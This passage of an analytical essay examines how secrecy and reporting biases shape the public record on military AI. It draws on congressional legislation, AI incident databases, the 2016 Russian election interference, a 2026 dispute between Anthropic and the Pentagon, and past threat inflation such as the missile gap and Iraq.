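The pattern extends beyond Congress. In a trial described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers used a language model to sort more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents, and national security was among the three sectors with the most coverage. CSET, a Georgetown centre, runs the Observatory, so the two results draw on the same collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* now covers more than 1,000 of these documents, but most are American, and the project calls its patterns indicative until a systematic check is complete.

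The content of the laws gives critics more evidence. In a second post on the 147 texts, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that Congress mostly ordered studies, supported AI projects and brought people together. Very few texts set performance requirements. More texts promoted development and adoption than addressed risks, and about twice as many addressed risks as actual harms. One section requires a trial of AI to manage aircraft refuelling, and another calls for a policy to spread easy-to-use AI tools through the intelligence agencies. A count by topic would treat both as attention to military AI, though neither addresses whether the software makes dangerous mistakes.

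Some sections do address harm, including guidance on human oversight and the appropriate use of autonomous weapons. Others require assessments of the threat from drone swarms or cyberattacks. To learn whether lawmakers examine their own side's uses as critically as an enemy's, a researcher would have to code each section by whose use it covers and whether it encourages, limits or defends against that use. The Observatory's summary doesn't include this coding. It does show that Congress was clearly aware of the subject, so any gap is in how critically Congress examined it.

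### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect harm that has reportedly happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two largest. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. In spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied most submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor, in which language models sort clusters of news articles. It held 14,530 entries at the time, including 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

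The OECD monitor's entries on military AI include some about the United States and American suppliers, so public databases do not contain only the misdeeds of rivals. In November 2025 it logged *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, about an American arms maker. On 1 May 2026 it logged *Pentagon Signs AI Agreements with Tech Giants for Secret Military Operations*, about deals with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. On 2 May it logged *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks*, about a targeting error in Iran that reportedly killed more than 160 civilians.

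These cases entered the database because journalists wrote about them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such collections reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur, and that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media. Mengesha and colleagues give terrorism-related incidents as an example of cases that governments suppress for national security. A successful secret operation would probably be even less likely to be recorded, since the databases' definitions require some harm or danger that a journalist can describe.

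*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, notes that the incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI actors. Because the databases rely on the English-language press, they may cover open uses of AI by American companies and agencies better than similar uses elsewhere, even while missing those organizations' secret uses. A tally by country would mix these two errors, which skew the American figure in opposite directions.

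Some large gaps in incident data have little to do with secrecy. From February 2020 to July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3 percent of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2 percent in the AI Incident Database, according to the latter's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. The article describes the gap as structural and doesn't blame the databases. Anyone who finds few intelligence cases also has to consider structural causes before blaming classification.

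As a remedy, Mengesha and colleagues propose asking a precise question and estimating harm and exposure separately. For military AI, the question might be how many air strikes planned with a language model's help hit the wrong target each year. An analyst would need the number of wrong strikes and the total number of strikes planned that way, but neither is public. Under the proposed method, the analyst abstains if experts can't agree on a range or if the range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Abstaining would at least prevent readers from mistaking an empty entry for a low risk.

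### The surprise of 2016

Another test of the claim is what happened when a hidden activity became visible. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole and leaked e-mails from the Democratic Party, and a company in St Petersburg ran fake American accounts on social media. Many Americans were astonished. If missing reports had kept the danger off the agenda, attention should have risen once the reports appeared.

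The earlier record may have misled people, since security firms had rarely stressed the civilian targets of APT28, one of the groups behind the hacking. Yet much of the relevant information was public. The *New York Times Magazine* had described the St Petersburg company in 2015, and researchers had linked APT28 to a hack of the German parliament that year. Americans largely did not draw the lesson from this information, so secrecy explains only part of the surprise.

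Policy did change afterwards. In July 2017 Congress passed new sanctions on Russia by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House, and that autumn the FBI set up its task force on foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center also gained a mandate and the prospect of Pentagon money to counter foreign propaganda, though senators had introduced the underlying bill in March 2016, before the public knew of the hack.

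The timing helps to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the events themselves. US intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia for the thefts on 7 October 2016, but the burst of legislation came only after Donald Trump's victory, which gave Democrats a strong reason to care and turned the interference into a question about the president. The effect of disclosure is easier to isolate in September 2017, when Facebook disclosed that the St Petersburg company had bought about 3,000 political advertisements. The election was long over, so the news was the disclosure itself, and within six weeks senators had introduced a bill to regulate online political advertising. Disclosure apparently put the subject on the agenda, although the bill never became law.

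Public opinion moved less than one might expect. Gallup found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Russia rose from 65 percent in February 2016 to 70 percent a year later, the same level as in February 2015, after Russia seized Crimea.

The episode is also limited as a test of selective silence because it revealed a rival's operation. The new units looked for more foreign campaigns, which probably made the published record more one-sided. Disclosures about a government's own side can change policy too. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme two years later. After researchers exposed the pro-American fake accounts in 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its covert information operations. The responses may have differed less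 because of secrecy than because of who was affected, since the phone records belonged to American voters and the fake accounts were aimed at people abroad.

### The row of 2026

The public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon at first seems a better test, because it exposed an American use of AI. The military's use of Claude drew little public debate for more than a year, then became front-page news early in 2026. By June, delegates in Geneva were discussing the Maven targeting software. That sequence fits the idea that earlier omissions had kept the subject off the agenda.

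The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate because the United States began bombing Iran within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Diplomats would have had reason to discuss American targeting software even if Anthropic had quietly signed. The dispute was also newsworthy in itself because it involved a president, a famous company and a deadline. The Pentagon had already disclosed the basic facts in July 2025, when it announced its contracts with four AI companies, but that caused far less controversy than the dispute did the following February.

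The databases can't settle the matter. The OECD monitor's total had risen to about 18,857 entries by November 2026, some 30 percent more than in the spring, but this covers every kind of incident. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks shares by theme for this reason, but it appeared in February, too early to capture the effects of the dispute. A rise in military entries after February would be hard to interpret anyway, because comparing two periods works only if an incident's chance of being reported stays about the same, and a public dispute changes that chance. Journalists start to ask whether AI played a part in each strike, so practices that existed before the dispute are recorded as new entries.

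Researchers could compare the 37 AI sections in the fiscal 2026 act, which predate the row, with those in the next act to see whether Congress demands more testing, reporting or limits. An increase could reflect the war instead. For research funding, they would need to compare grant proposals for the study of military AI from before and after the row, including those that funders rejected. For public opinion, they would need a poll that asked the same question in late 2025 and again in 2026. No published study seems to have assembled this evidence.

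September 2026 may be the most useful moment to study, because it resembles Facebook's disclosure nine years earlier. The Intercept published the text of the Pentagon's contracts months after the main air campaign ended. If hearings, bills or questions to ministers on military AI increased in the following weeks, the documents would be a more plausible cause than the fighting. Anthropic's court cases were also in the news in those weeks, so a researcher would have to look for effects specific to the contracts, such as a legislator asking about "minimal refusal rates".

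In 2026, disclosure let outsiders debate particular clauses and products, which nobody could do while the contracts were secret. It is still unknown whether disclosure changed how much policymakers care about military AI, beyond what the war would have done anyway.

### When secrecy makes a threat look larger

Missing information can also make a danger look larger than it is. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets would have well over a hundred long-range missiles by 1961. After studying satellite photographs, analysts estimated that there were between 10 and 25 launchers. Soviet secrecy had created the uncertainty, and American politicians and parts of the armed forces had reasons to assume the worst. Outsiders who doubted the gap had no photographs of their own to check the claim.

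Iraq is a more troubling example, because it also weakens the argument that officials with clearances know better. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the public version of the assessment had left out caveats in the classified one, so the public saw more certainty than the analysts had expressed. But the classified version was also wrong about the weapons. Legislators with clearances could read the caveats, but they had no independent way to check the conclusion.

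Claims about a rival's military AI have the same weakness. An official who says China is about to overtake the United States in AI targeting can cite secret evidence that sceptics can't examine. Khlaaf and Myers West regard the supposed arms race as unsubstantiated and think it serves those who want to deploy AI quickly. They may be too dismissive, since secrecy also prevents outsiders from showing that the race is imaginary. Still, the incentives favour alarm, because an agency may receive a larger budget if it warns of a threat and will be blamed if it dismisses a real one.

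Exaggerating about rivals and staying silent about one's own side are separate errors, so correcting one doesn't correct the other, but both distort a ranking in the same direction. A reader who overestimates a rival's operations by half and sees only half of those run by allies will think the rival is three times as active, relative to the allies, as it really is.

Secrecy can also inflate suspicion of one's own government. The OECD monitor's entry on Iran, which a language model summarized from press reports, attributes the civilian deaths to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". The public record does not establish that AI caused such an error. The cause could have been an out-of-date map, a hurried officer, or software unrelated to language models. While the investigation files stay secret, critics can blame AI and the Pentagon can decline to discuss it. Researchers who download the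 database will count one more AI incident regardless.
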